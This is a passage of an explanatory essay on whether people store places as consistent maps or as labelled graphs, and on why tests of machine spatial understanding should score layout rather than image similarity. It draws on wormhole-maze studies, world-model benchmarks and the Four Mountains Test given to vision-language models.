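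(p · q − d₁d₂ cos α)² + (p × q − d₁d₂ sin α)²

p · q means p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, and p × q means p₁q₂ − p₂q₁, where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the rightward and upward parts of each step. Suppose the labels are 4 metres, a left turn of 90 degrees and 2 metres, so the terms with the labels are 0 and 8. If the sheet has the same lengths and turn, the misfit is 0. If the other corridors reduce the turn on the sheet to 60 degrees but leave the lengths unchanged, the two products become 4 and about 6.9, and the misfit is about 17. The computer adds up the misfits for the whole maze and moves the points until it can find no nearby arrangement with a lower total. The total can fall to zero in an ordinary maze but not in the wormhole maze, where the sheet is consistent with itself but not with everything the walker experienced.

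This compromise predicted people's shortcuts about as well as the labelled graph did. For the first experiment, its predictions were off by an average of 15 degrees and the graph's by 12. For the second, its predictions were off by 2 degrees and the graph's by 6. Neither difference was statistically significant. Baumann and Mallot prefer the map because it needs fewer numbers, 82 compared with 162 for the graph. They also point out that a map lets people improve their knowledge more efficiently. Measuring a street again corrects a single label in a graph, but on a map it can also improve the estimates of other distances.

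The analysis shows that a flat map could account for much of what Warren and colleagues observed, but it is weaker evidence that people have such a map. With 10 people in one experiment and 11 in the other, the comparison could easily miss a real difference between the models. Of the two compromises the computer found, Baumann and Mallot used the one that predicted the shortcuts better, although the other agreed better with the labels. Counting each model's parameters is also debatable, because Baumann and Mallot derived them from the maze instead of fitting them to the walkers' behavior. They also measured each shortcut relative to the corridor where it began, so a person could line up the map differently at each starting point, which removes some of the conflict between opposite shortcuts.

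*Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments* (Glennerster, 2020) also compared models of how people point in wormhole mazes, and came to the opposite conclusion. One model allowed only a distorted map, while the other also allowed regions to rotate independently, so they no longer formed a single map. The second model fitted better, though a model with more freedom usually fits somewhat better.

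Ordinary pointing tasks may never show whether people rely on a map or a labelled graph. Muryy and Glennerster (2021), in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, point out that the labels in a graph could become so accurate with experience that people would point as well as they would with a map. Only answers that contradict one another can therefore count against a single map.

### Two rooms that overlap

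McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, tested a smaller impossibility and found that people largely ignored it. Half of their 64 participants learned two ordinary virtual rooms, side by side and joined by a hallway. The other half learned rooms that were each 4.1 metres wide inside but together took up only 7.2 metres, so a strip 1 metre wide belonged to both. Each room contained four objects. Because of the overlap, an object near the inner wall of the left-hand room could be further right than one near the inner wall of the right-hand room.

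People walked to where they remembered each object almost as accurately in the overlapping rooms as in the ordinary rooms, missing by an average of 34 cm compared with 32 cm. The participants from the overlapping rooms then used a desktop computer to arrange pictures of the objects on an overhead view of the floor. McAvan and McNamara scored these maps with bidimensional regression. The maps had an average distortion index of 45 when compared with the overlapping layout that participants had walked through, but only 27 when compared with the ordinary layout, which they had never experienced. Nobody put the middle objects in their reversed order.

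McAvan and McNamara conclude that people represented the impossible space with an incorrect map that obeys ordinary geometry, rather than with a flexible graph. They cite other experiments with similar results. People who had walked along a virtual hallway that should have crossed itself pointed back to the start as if parts of the hallway had been longer or shorter, so that it never crossed itself. People who learned the positions of objects on curved virtual surfaces often pointed as if the surface were flat, even when they knew it was curved.

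The maps are not decisive, however, because the task required people to put every object in one position on one flat floor. Participants in the wormhole maze also drew ordinary plans, even though their shortcuts had contradicted such plans. A pointing task, which left more room for inconsistent answers, had participants imagine standing at one object and facing a second, then point to a third. People who had learned the overlapping rooms were off by 45 degrees on average, compared with 17 degrees for the others. Where the two layouts put the target in opposite directions, the overlapping-rooms group was off by 82 degrees. On those questions, someone who firmly believed in the ordinary layout would have been off by nearly 180 degrees, and someone who guessed would have averaged 90. The group's answers therefore suggest uncertainty, or a mixture of both layouts, more than one clear map.

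McAvan and McNamara end by describing coherent maps of each room on a "globally inconsistent primary map", which is close to a graph. Their findings may be compatible with the wormhole results if people even out small conflicts and leave large ones alone. People could make the overlapping rooms fit by remembering each as half a metre narrower, but to make the wormhole maze fit, they would have had to move an object several metres and turn part of the maze by a right angle.

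### Open courtyards and closed corridors

The form of people's knowledge also depends on what they can see while they learn. Nautilus' *Orientation Without a Master Plan* describes an experiment by Meilinger and Strickrodt in which people memorised the positions of seven virtual objects. Some saw them all in one open space, and later recalled them all equally quickly. Others saw the same arrangement divided among linked corridors. They took longer to recall objects in the next corridor than in their own, and longer still for objects two corridors away. A control experiment showed that neither walking nor seeing the objects one after another caused the difference.

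In *The format of the cognitive map depends on the structure of the environment*, Peer, Nadar and Epstein compared three virtual environments with the same network of connections. These were an open courtyard with patios joined by paths, a set of rooms joined by corridors, and a set of rooms connected only by teleporters. Most people who learned the courtyard formed knowledge that reflected its true distances and directions. Most who learned the teleporter version formed something closer to a graph. In the corridor version, some people formed a map and others a graph.

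The dispute over whether the human cognitive map is a map or a graph may therefore arise partly from which places experimenters have used. Warren and colleagues' maze had high hedges, and people saw one object at a time, which would favour a graph. In *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, Peer, Brunec and colleagues suggest that the same person may have both and use whichever suits the place and the task. The woman could have an accurate map of the market square, where she can see everything at once, and know the streets beyond it only as a graph.

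### How many people have accurate survey knowledge

People also differ in how much of a layout they learn, even with the same experience of it. Ishikawa and Montello (2006) drove students along two routes through an unfamiliar neighbourhood once a week for ten weeks. Some knew the layout well after the first trip, while others had hardly improved by the last. Weisberg and colleagues (2014) had people learn two separate routes through a virtual environment and then the paths between them. Some could point accurately from one route to buildings on the other, some could point accurately only to buildings on the same route, and some pointed poorly everywhere.

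Chrastil and Warren report an earlier experiment in which people explored their hedge maze freely and then tried to take straight-line shortcuts. About half had errors close to the 90 degrees expected from guessing, and only 12% had errors of around 20 degrees. The average error was around 70 degrees, so the remaining 38% must have averaged about 60. These people had only a short time to learn one maze, so the share of people with accurate survey knowledge of their own neighbourhood may be much higher. In the first wormhole experiment, Warren and colleagues excluded 13 of 52 people because they had not learned to find the objects quickly enough, so its results describe only the better navigators.

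There is therefore no single human standard for a machine to meet. A tester who claims that a machine is as accurate as people, or that it organises its knowledge as they do, has to specify which people, in what kind of place and after how much experience. For example, a machine with a consistent map might resemble most people in a courtyard but few people in a set of rooms joined by teleporters. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same views of the same place and report the spread of human scores as well as the average. A machine with an error of 70 degrees in Chrastil and Warren's maze would match the human average, but it would do better than the half who were close to guessing and far worse than the 12% who knew the layout.

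## The case for scoring layout instead of appearance

Software that generates or reconstructs places usually produces images, so its makers tend to score it by comparing those images with real ones. For example, a system given photographs of a street from three corners may have to produce the view from the fourth, and it scores well if its picture resembles the photograph taken there.

The case against using such scores to test spatial understanding has four steps:

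- Image scores reward a match in pixels, or in visual features that a neural network has learned.
- Two images can match closely while showing different layouts, and differ widely while showing the same one.
- Finding the way, planning and talking about places depend on layout.
- A test of spatial understanding should therefore score layout.

Even if this argument succeeds, it only supports comparing a machine with the true layout. Comparing the machine with human cognitive maps requires further reasons, because the argument is not about people.

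### How image scores work

*Wanderland* (2025), which describes a simulator for robots and similar systems, uses three common scores. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two images pixel by pixel. Subtract the brightness of each pixel in one image from that of the same pixel in the other, square the difference, and average over all pixels. This gives the mean squared error (MSE). If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, then:

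PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

The result is in decibels (dB), and higher is better. Cutting the error to a tenth adds 10 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images instead of single pixels. It depends on whether the patches have the same average brightness and the same contrast, and on whether their light and dark parts coincide. For two patches with average brightness m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance c:

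SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + k₁)(2c + k₂) ÷ ((m₁² + m₂² + k₁)(v₁ + v₂ + k₂))

The small constants k₁ and k₂ prevent division by zero. The score for a whole image is the average over its patches. *DSSIM* (2022), which adapts the index to other kinds of data, notes that the index reaches 1 only for identical images and can fall as low as −1. It turns negative when the covariance does, which happens when one patch tends to be light where the other is dark.

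The third score, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), uses a neural network already trained on another task, such as recognising objects. It measures how much the network's internal activity differs between the two images, so lower is better. To test this approach, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgements in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. People saw a patch of a photograph and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. The network-based distances agreed with their choices much better than PSNR or SSIM did. The patches were only 64 pixels square, partly because the researchers wanted people to judge low-level similarity. A patch that small might show some brickwork or a door handle, but not where the door is in the street.

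### Four landmarks on a plan

Suppose someone draws the woman's town as a plan of 10 by 10 white cells, each 100 metres across, with north at the top. Four cells are black and mark the corners of a rectangle. Her home is in the fourth column from the left and the third row from the bottom. The bakery is three cells above her home, the bookshop is four cells to the right of her home, and the park is at the remaining corner. The table compares four altered copies with this plan. The SSIM column gives values calculated over the whole plan as one patch, with the usual constants, 0.0001 and 0.0009.

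| Change to the plan | Cells changed | MSE | PSNR | SSIM | Pairs of landmarks with the right distance and direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour inverted | 100 | 1 | 0 dB | −0.08 | 6 of 6 |
| All four landmarks moved one cell east | 8 | 0.08 | 11.0 dB | −0.03 | 6 of 6 |
| All four landmarks erased | 4 | 0.04 | 14.0 dB | 0.02 | 0 of 6 |
| Bookshop moved to the north-west corner | 2 | 0.02 | 17.0 dB | 0.74 | 3 of 6 |

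Inverting the colours changes every cell by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. The PSNR is then 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Yet the inverted plan is as useful as the original, because the bookshop is still four cells east and three cells south of the bakery.

Moving the bookshop turns its old cell white and a new one black. Two cells in a hundred change, giving an error of 0.02 and a PSNR of 10 log₁₀(50), or about 17 dB. This is the best score in the table, but anyone using this copy to walk from the bakery to the bookshop would set off north-west instead of south-east. The PSNR would be the same if the bookshop had moved by a single cell, because the formula doesn't measure how far anything has moved.

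The two copies with the correct layout rank last on both image scores, below a blank sheet. The final column shows a simple layout score, which checks the distance and direction between each pair of landmarks. Like bidimensional regression, it ignores the colours and the position of the whole drawing on the sheet.

This failure is easy to produce with a plan that is 96% empty, and inverted street colours would not occur by accident. The example shows that image scores can rank layouts wrongly, but not how often they do so with realistic images.

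### Shifted photographs and blank backgrounds

Some of the same failures occur in practice. *Joint attitude estimation and 3D neural reconstruction of non-cooperative space objects* (2025) reports that SSIM gave a completely black image a better score than the model's renderings. The researchers blame the uniform background of their simulated images, which corresponds to the empty cells of the plan.

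Small shifts can sharply lower image-similarity scores, even for ordinary photographs. *Sharp Monocular View Synthesis in Less Than a Second* (2025) found that moving an image sideways by 1% lowered its PSNR to 11.2 and its SSIM to 0.375, close to the 10.7 and 0.351 for a mean image, which has lost all the detail. Blurring, however, tends to raise PSNR, according to *DIRT* (2026), which presents a method for generating new views from live video.

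Many engineers have responded by using learned scores. The 1% shift affected LPIPS less, and in *MS-GS* (2025) another learned score, DreamSim, hardly changed when the image moved by a few pixels. This is appropriate, because moving a whole image doesn't change the relations between the things in it. But these experiments don't show how much a learned score would change if one building were in the wrong place and everything else were right, which is the error that matters for layout.

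Researchers can design an image score that responds to geometry. *Appreciate the View* (2025) tested one by replacing the correct view of an object with accurate views from other angles. The error grew as the camera moved around the object, dipped near the far side, then rose again before returning to zero after a full circle. The score responds to viewpoint, but the dip suggests that it still depends on appearance. On the far side, the camera is as far around the object from the correct position as it can be, but many objects look much the same from the front and the back.

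### Does a better picture mean better navigation?

The woman can work out the way from the bakery to the bookshop from the layout alone, so it may seem obvious that navigation depends on layout. It is less obvious that machines navigate by layout, or that the machines that produce the best images are worse at it.

In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) redecorated simulated houses without altering their floor plans. They first trained eight kinds of software agent to find an object, such as a bed, in each of five houses, using only images from a simulated camera. Then they changed one thing at a time and tested the agents from the same starting points. Clutter made no difference, and new lighting made very little. New materials on the walls, floors and ceilings cut the average success rate from 94% to 66%,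 although every route to the object was still open. The drop varied widely between houses, with success falling from 96% to 87% in one and from 90% to 32% in another. Each house was tested with only one new colour scheme.

The agents had evidently not learned the floor plan in a form they could use after redecoration. Either they had learned sequences of views instead, or they had learned something about the layout but could no longer tell where they were in it. Both explanations are consistent with the success rates.

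A small change to the image could hurt performance more than a larger one. One kind of agent, which learned to interpret images from scratch, found the original goal object 94% of the time but a replacement of the same type only 58% of the time. The swap shifted the image's colours by about one level on a scale from 0 to 255. New lighting shifted them by about five levels, yet the same agent still succeeded 95% of the time.

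Across all the changes, though, larger differences between images tended to go with larger drops in success. The drop in success had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the shift in colours and 0.86 with the average difference between corresponding pixels, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Much of the correlation with colour came from repainting, which caused both the largest colour shifts and the most failures. Without the repainted houses, that correlation was 0.37.

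In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether better video leads to better action. They tested 14 models that predict what a robot will see as it acts, and averaged 16 measures of the videos into one score. This score had a correlation of 0.825 with people's ratings of the videos, but only 0.360 with how often a simulated robot succeeded at a task by following a model's plan. The result shows that pleasing video is not enough for successful action, but it is weaker evidence about layout, because the tasks involved things like pressing a bell on a table, not crossing a building, and the combined score already included the accuracy of depth. Shang and colleagues also tried only six models as planners, too few for a dependable correlation.

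Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) included a navigation task in *World-in-World*. An agent received a photograph taken at its destination, used a video model to predict what it would see along several possible paths, and then chose a path. The researchers too found that visual quality did not guarantee success, but the predicted images still helped. An agent that followed simple rules reached its destination in 3 of 144 trials on its own and in 33 with a video model that they had trained further on recorded movements.

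A system that predicts images may still get layout right. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, observes that a model of pixels can support planning, while a 3D model can be inaccurate or have no effect on what the agent does. The score should depend on whether the predicted kitchen is through the right door, which a tester can check in either a video or a map.

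### Video generators that return to the same place

Video generators allow a more direct check, because a tester can send the virtual camera away and bring it back. *Orbia* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 27 models. Nineteen were "world models", which generate video in response to movement commands or a camera path, and eight were general video generators that start from an image and a written instruction. Each model began with a single picture of a real or simulated place. The camera then followed one of six kinds of path, such as circling a landmark or moving past it to look at something new, and returned to its starting point.

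The starting picture doesn't show everything the camera passes on these paths, so the model has to invent the rest. There is no correct version to compare the invented parts with, but the model should show the same thing when the camera returns. Lu and colleagues therefore compared the second visit with the first. They measured appearance with image scores and learned features. For geometry, they estimated depth and camera positions with a separate network and checked whether the surfaces from the two visits coincided.

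Among the world models, Lyra2 led on several measures of appearance, HY-WorldPlay on one measure of depth, and SolarWM-H3 on surface agreement. Lu and colleagues conclude that tests should check separately whether a model keeps visual details and whether it keeps the 3D layout. But the margins are small. On surface agreement, the three models scored 58.1, 59.1 and 59.5 out of 100, so the change of leader might not appear if the test were repeated.

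Lu and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing general visual quality, measured with standard image and video scores, with how well each model kept the scene consistent. The rank correlation was only 0.33 among the world models and 0.21 among the general video generators. LingBot-World v2 ranked second of the 19 world models for visual quality but fourteenth for whether its views could belong to one 3D scene. Gen3C ranked seventeenth for visual quality but first for preserving the starting picture. Over a minute of video, the general generators lost an average of 2 points for quality and 7 for local geometry, so a viewer could easily miss the deterioration in geometry.

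Image scores work much better when they compare two views from the same position. Ranking the 19 world models by LPIPS between the first visit and the return gives nearly the same order as ranking them by surface agreement, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 when calculated from the published scores. Better models may just be better at both, but the two scores are also directly connected, because a model that moves the bookshop between visits will produce a second view that doesn't match the first. The argument against image scores is therefore much weaker when the tester fixes the viewpoint and only wants to rank models.

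A whole-image score is poor at catching individual mistakes. The landmarks in *Orbia* typically filled about 5% of the picture, slightly more than the 4% of cells they occupied on the plan. Lu and colleagues scored each landmark separately because an average over the scene can hide a missing landmark.

*WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that layout can also survive, up to a point, while appearance changes, as in the inverted plan. The study tested ten world models for up to three minutes at a time, while a software agent steered the camera in response to what each model generated. When the camera turned away briefly or moved only a little, the models often kept the coarse layout while textures and small details drifted. After longer movements, or when the camera came back from a new direction, they frequently generated something incompatible with the earlier view, and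 sometimes a different scene.

Their scores don't clearly show layout outlasting texture. A vision-language model compared frames from nearby viewpoints and rated their consistency from 0 to 10, and all ten world models averaged lower on layout than on texture. AlayaWorld, which did best on layout, averaged 6.1 for layout and 6.7 for texture. These averages combine short and long excursions, and a 6 for layout may not mean the same as a 6 for texture. It is also unclear how well the vision-language model can assess layout, because Wang and colleagues describe such models' spatial reasoning as limited and gave the agent that steered the camera extra tools for that reason. The evidence that layout can outlast texture therefore consists mainly of examples.

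Scores for layout can also depend on how a model has to answer. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) compared models that answer in text with models that generate images. The image generators were competitive when they could mark the answer in the picture, but the text models were clearly better at problems that required combining several spatial relations. A model that fails to give the coordinates of the bookshop may therefore represent its location correctly but be bad at giving coordinates. The same problem affects scores for maps that models write or draw. Tests such as 4MT-VLM instead change the view while keeping the layout the same.

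### Reasons for using people as the standard

For the argument so far, the true layout would be a sufficient standard. The reasons for comparing machines with people depend on whether "human-aligned" means matching people's accuracy, the form of their knowledge or their errors.

LPIPS and the combined score in *WorldArena* are human-aligned in yet another sense, since they agree with people's judgements of images. But when people rate a picture of a street as realistic, they aren't judging where the street leads. A high correlation with human ratings is therefore no evidence that a machine understands places as people do.

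Human accuracy is useful mainly for interpreting a machine's score. Suppose a model sees twenty photographs of a building and points towards the kitchen no better than chance. If people who see the same photographs point within 20 degrees, the pictures contained enough information and the model failed to use it. If people also do no better than chance, the question may be unanswerable from the photographs. Human accuracy can also be a reasonable minimum for a machine meant to replace a human guide, but it makes little sense as a maximum, because a more accurate machine would be a better guide.

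The argument for copying the form of human knowledge is that a cognitive map works for questions nobody anticipated. *Spatial Intelligence from a Cognitive Map Perspective* (2026) surveys research on machines and treats cognitive maps as a blueprint for them. It defines a cognitive map as an abstract, global and persistent internal representation of space, and sorts research by whether it concerns building the map, reasoning with it or generating something from it. These properties would help the woman's town guide, human or machine. An abstract map leaves out the colour of the bakery, a persistent one retains the bookshop's location when the shop is out of sight, and a global one relates the positions of two shops that nobody has ever seen together.

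Several recent systems follow this idea. *Loc3R-VLM* (Qu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites human cognitive maps as its inspiration for training a vision-language model to place each patch of a video on a view from above. The model also learns to work out from a written description where someone is standing, and to answer questions from that position. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) gives AI agents that explore street maps a memory of positions and road shapes, on the grounds that people's cognitive maps preserve global structure and not just local connections.

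These designs assume a common frame of reference, which is one side of the unsettled dispute over maps and graphs. A labelled graph is abstract and can be persistent, but it lacks such a frame. A single consistent map may be a good engineering choice even if it doesn't match how most people know most places.

These systems also learn from physical measurements rather than people's judgments. Qu and colleagues calculate the correct positions from the depth and camera data that come with their training videos. A model that learned perfectly from such data would not straighten street corners as Tversky's students did.

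Most tests for machines borrow a format from cognitive science and score the answers against the true layout. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) has models turn a written record of a journey into a grid or a network of places, a "cognitive mapping" task it takes from earlier tests of machines. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) uses research on people to guide its task design but says it does not directly replicate the categories of psychological ability tests. A high score on such tests shows that a machine can produce a correct answer in a format that people also use, but not that it stores the place as people do.

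Communication might be another reason for a machine to store places as people do, but only a weak one. People say "the shop past the church", which is a reason for a machine to speak that way too, and one that organised the town by landmarks and streets would have less translating to do. But a machine with exact coordinates can also work out which shop is past the church and describe it that way.

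Matching human errors is useful for both science and prediction. Many kinds of representation give the correct 500 metres between the bakery and the bookshop, so a correct answer reveals little about which kind produced it. Few would also give the woman's shorter estimate when the question leads by way of the park, so a machine that does is a better candidate for a model of her memory. To predict where visitors to a hospital will get lost, an architect needs a model that gets lost in the same places, and a perfect map of the hospital would not help.

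Even for the architect, though, the machine could store the building's true layout. It could keep a separate account of how visitors misremember that layout, and use it to warn them at the corridor that doesn't meet the lobby at a right angle.

### Objections to a human standard

A robot carrying a tray through a doorway needs to know the doorway's width to within a centimetre or two, and few people who walk through it every day could say how wide it is. For such a robot, exact geometry is better than anything organised like human memory, and human errors would be dangerous. This is a strong objection to making the form or the errors of human knowledge a goal for machines in general, though not to using human accuracy as a minimum.

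A defender of human-like maps could reply that the distortions are a side effect of useful habits. Remembering cities by state saves memory, and assuming that streets meet at right angles is a good guess in most towns when the view is unclear. A machine with limited memory or poor images might benefit from the same habits. But it should adopt them because they reduce its errors on average, which a tester would establish by comparing its answers with the true layout. The fact that people have these habits would only suggest that they are worth testing.

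Individual differences are a further difficulty, because a machine that reproduced the average answer might resemble nobody in particular.

The last objection applies to layout scoring whoever sets the standard. A map is useless to people who can't tell where they are on it, and they often work that out by recognising what they see. Two floors of a hotel can have the same plan, so a guest can tell them apart only by the carpet or the door numbers. *CoCoSI* (2026), a system in which several AI agents build a shared map from a long video, keeps the original video alongside the map because the map lacks fine details of appearance and timing. Srivastava and colleagues' agents may also have failed in the repainted houses because they couldn't recognise what they saw.

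A full test of whether a machine can find its way should include recognising places as well as knowing how they are arranged. Comparing pixels is still a poor way to score recognition, because a person has to recognise a bakery at night, in snow and from across the road, when almost every pixel differs from the view they remember.

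## Tests that change the view and keep the layout

The Four Mountains Test is a short psychological test of whether people can recognise a place after its appearance has changed. A person studies a computer-generated landscape and then looks for the same place among four new pictures. The correct picture shows it from another viewpoint, with different light, weather, colours and vegetation, so the two pictures share almost nothing except the layout of the mountains. Researchers have given the test to patients with brain damage for about twenty years, and a version for vision-language models appeared in September 2026.

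### The Four Mountains Test in people

*The 4 Mountains Test* (Chan, Gallaher and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual procedure. The participant studies a landscape for eight seconds, waits about two seconds, and has up to 20 seconds to choose one of four pictures. There are 15 questions, so guessing gives about four correct answers.

In *An association between human hippocampal volume and topographical memory* (Hartley and Harlow, 2012), the three wrong pictures are altered copies of the right landscape. In one, a mountain has moved; in another, two mountains have swapped places; and in the third, one or two mountains have a new shape. A person who remembers the mountains' shapes but not their positions can rule out only the third. Guessing among the other three pictures would give about five correct answers out of 15.

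Hartley, Bird and Chan (2006), in *The hippocampus is required for short-term topographical memory in humans*, tested five patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that contains place cells. All five had trouble remembering a layout for two seconds but could still match and remember non-spatial features. When the first picture stayed in view, so that they didn't have to remember the layout, two did well and two had mild difficulty. The fifth, whose damage extended beyond the hippocampus, did very badly. Comparing two views of a layout therefore seems to be partly separate from remembering a layout.

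Alzheimer's disease damages the hippocampus early, so doctors hope the test can detect it before dementia begins. In the study by Chan and colleagues, 20 healthy people averaged 11.1 out of 15, and 11 patients with mild Alzheimer's dementia averaged 4.6. The researchers also tested people with mild cognitive impairment, who have memory problems but still live independently. Ten with signs of Alzheimer's in their spinal fluid averaged 5.8, while nine without those signs averaged 9.6. With a cut-off of 8, the test correctly flagged all ten and wrongly flagged two of the nine.

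Wood, Moodley and colleagues (2016), in *Allocentric Spatial Memory Testing Predicts Conversion from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Dementia*, followed 15 such patients for two years, during which nine developed dementia. The same cut-off sorted 14 of the 15 correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because the researchers chose the cut-off that best fitted these patients. Healthy people's scores also fall with age. Michallat-Bragg, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the sensitivity of episodic and spatial memory tests*, tested 375 healthy people. The average score was 11.2 among those aged 18 to 35 and 8.6 among those aged 62 to 89, so many healthy older people must score 8 or less.

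Even healthy young adults miss about a quarter of the questions, so a machine that got everything right would do better than most people.

### Sixteen models and one person

In *4MT-VLM*, Frey (2026) built a version of the test for machines from 100 artificial landscapes, each with four peaks. Every landscape comes in five variants that keep the layout but offer different cues. The first marks the peaks with objects that differ in shape and colour, the second with objects that differ only in shape, and the third with objects that differ only in colour. The fourth shows bare peaks. The fifth lowers the camera into the valley, so the peaks stand on the horizon.

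The camera moves around the landscape by 0, 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees between the first picture and the four options. The lighting and other surface details change even when the camera stays put, so a model cannot answer by matching pixels. The models receive all five pictures together, so forgetting the layout cannot explain a failure. This makes the task closer to the version in which patients could still see the first picture.

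The wrong options are other landscapes from the set, and Frey chose them by how much their layouts differ from the right one. The difference between landscapes i and j is:

D(i, j) = the minimum over φ of (1/K) Σₖ ‖R(φ)pᵢₖ − pⱼₖ‖

K is the number of landmarks, pᵢₖ is the position of landmark k in landscape i, and R(φ) turns the landscape by the angle φ. The result is the smallest average distance between matching landmarks that can be reached by laying one plan over the other and turning it.

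Measured from the centre of the rectangle, the woman's home is at (−200, −150), the bakery at (−200, 150), the bookshop at (200, −150) and the park at (200, 150). If a second town has the same layout turned by 90 degrees, D is 0, because turning it back makes all four landmarks coincide. If the second town differs only in that its bookshop is 100 metres further east, at (300, −150), any turn would move the other three landmarks out of place. The best match leaves the bookshop 100 metres off and the others in place, so D is 25 metres. If the bakery and the bookshop swap places instead, D is 250 metres. Unlike bidimensional regression, this measure does not resize the plan, so a town of the same shape but twice the size counts as different.

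In the main test, the closest wrong option typically differed from the right one by 6.8 metres. Sixteen models and one person answered the same 100 questions, 20 for each camera movement. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

| | Same viewpoint | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | All rotated views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 100% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 75% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 45% | 31% |
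| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 45% | 50% | 15% | 45% | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 15% | 19% |
| All 16 models | 61% | 32% | 21% | 15% | 23% | 23% |

GPT-5.6 Luna recognised every landscape from the original viewpoint, even though the wrong options had very similar layouts. It evidently detected the differences but could not use them once the camera had moved. It got 25 of the 80 rotated questions right, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 31 right, which guessing would almost never achieve, although it did worse than GPT-5.6 Luna from the original viewpoint.

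At 135 degrees, the models together got only 48 of 320 questions right. Guessing would give about 80, so something in the pictures must have led them to wrong options. Frey suspects they compare the options with a mirror image of the first picture. That would work fairly well from the opposite side, where left and right change places, but it would mislead them at angles in between. This explanation fits the fact that scores recovered at 180 degrees, though Frey did not test it directly.

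Larger models did better only when the viewpoint stayed the same. Frey compared four models from the Qwen2.5-VL family, with 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They recognised 30%, 55%, 75% and 75% of the landscapes from the original viewpoint, but 29%, 31%, 18% and 20% from rotated viewpoints. A second family, InternVL3.5, showed a similar pattern. The comparison covers only models that anyone can download, because Google and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of theirs, so it is unknown whether size helps the strongest models.

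Instructions on how to approach the task did not help much either. Frey tried six with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, including rotating the peaks mentally, working outwards from one landmark, and imagining the scene from above. The model's scores on rotated views ranged from 14% to 24%. A stronger model might benefit more from the same instructions.

### How different the wrong options are

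Frey then replaced the wrong options with landscapes that typically differed from the right one by at least 31.4 metres, and changed nothing else. On rotated views, Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 39% to 85% and GPT-5.6 Luna from 31% to 55%. None of the downloadable models that Frey retested improved significantly. Frey concludes that the two commercial models have a cognitive map, but a coarse one.

The improvement is good evidence that both models use some information about layout. If they had relied only on colours or textures, moving the landmarks in the wrong options should have made little difference. Whether 31 metres is a large difference depends on how much these landscapes usually differ. Frey took the new wrong options from the middle of the range of differences, so they were about as unlike the right landscape as a landscape picked at random. Gemini 3.8 Flash could therefore usually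 tell a rotated place from unrelated places, but not from places that closely resembled it.

Gemini may have done this without representing distances. The clockwise order of the four landmarks is the same from every viewpoint. Four distinguishable landmarks have six possible clockwise orders, so a randomly arranged wrong option has the right order one time in six. Someone who knew only the order, and guessed whenever several options shared it, would score about 78%. That is close to Gemini's 85%, though the calculation assumes that a model can tell the landmarks apart, which is harder when the peaks are bare. Wrong options that kept the order and changed only the distances would test whether a model knows more than the order.

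Changing the number of landmarks gave a similar result. On rotated views, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 15% with one landmark and 75% with six, while the largest Qwen2.5-VL model improved only from 12% to 19%. But the wrong options also differed more from the correct one in scenes with more landmarks, by 28.6 metres with six and 0.9 metres with one. A single landmark gives almost no layout to recognise, because rotating the plan can remove every difference except in the landmark's distance from the centre.

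### Whose mistakes the models make

Someone with a rough idea of a layout should most often confuse it with the wrong option that resembles it most. The person Frey tested chose that option in 10 of 14 mistakes. The models chose the most similar wrong option in 30% of their 1,092 mistakes, the next most similar in 37% and the least similar in 33%, about what one would expect if layout had no effect on their choices.

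This shows that most of the models did not fail as the person did, but it is weaker evidence about the best ones. Most of the mistakes came from models that were close to guessing on rotated views, and guesses fall evenly on all three wrong options. The mistakes Gemini and GPT-5.6 made with the more widely spaced options would be more informative, because they were clearly using layout in that test.

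Frey also examined whether models and people found the same questions hard, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more often than chance would predict from their scores, and 1 when they agree completely. Pairs of models averaged 0.18, and pairs of a model and the person averaged 0.05. The difference in scores alone could explain this gap. If the person gets 86 of 100 questions right and a model gets 30, they can agree on at most 44. Their kappa then cannot exceed about 0.13, whereas two models that each get 30 right could reach 1.

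Every human score comes from one participant. That person's 82% proves that the pictures contain enough information, but it does not show how well people usually do. The instructions also differed. The person was told that the wrong options contained the same landmarks in a different arrangement, photographed from the same direction as the right one. The models were told only that the other options showed different landscapes, and had to explain their choice in two to four sentences.

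GPT-5.6 Luna's score of 31% equals the average score of the Alzheimer's patients on the original test, 4.6 out of 15. This does not mean that the model has a similar impairment, because the wrong options in the two tests were created differently and the patients had to remember a landscape they could no longer see.

### Walking tours of real cities

Artificial landscapes may put models at a disadvantage, since most of their training pictures show real places. *KilometerVision* (Mahendran, King and colleagues, 2026) used 235 videos of people walking through cities around the world. A program compared one frame per second with Google's street photographs to work out the camera's position and direction. People marked only the start and end of each walk. The researchers used the resulting maps to produce 1,000 questions about clips of up to ten minutes, or about a kilometre on foot. Each question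 had five options, so chance was 20%.

The questions cover landmark, route and survey knowledge:

- For landmarks, the model sees a photograph and has to decide whether the place appeared in the video and, if so, how far it is in a straight line from where the video ends.
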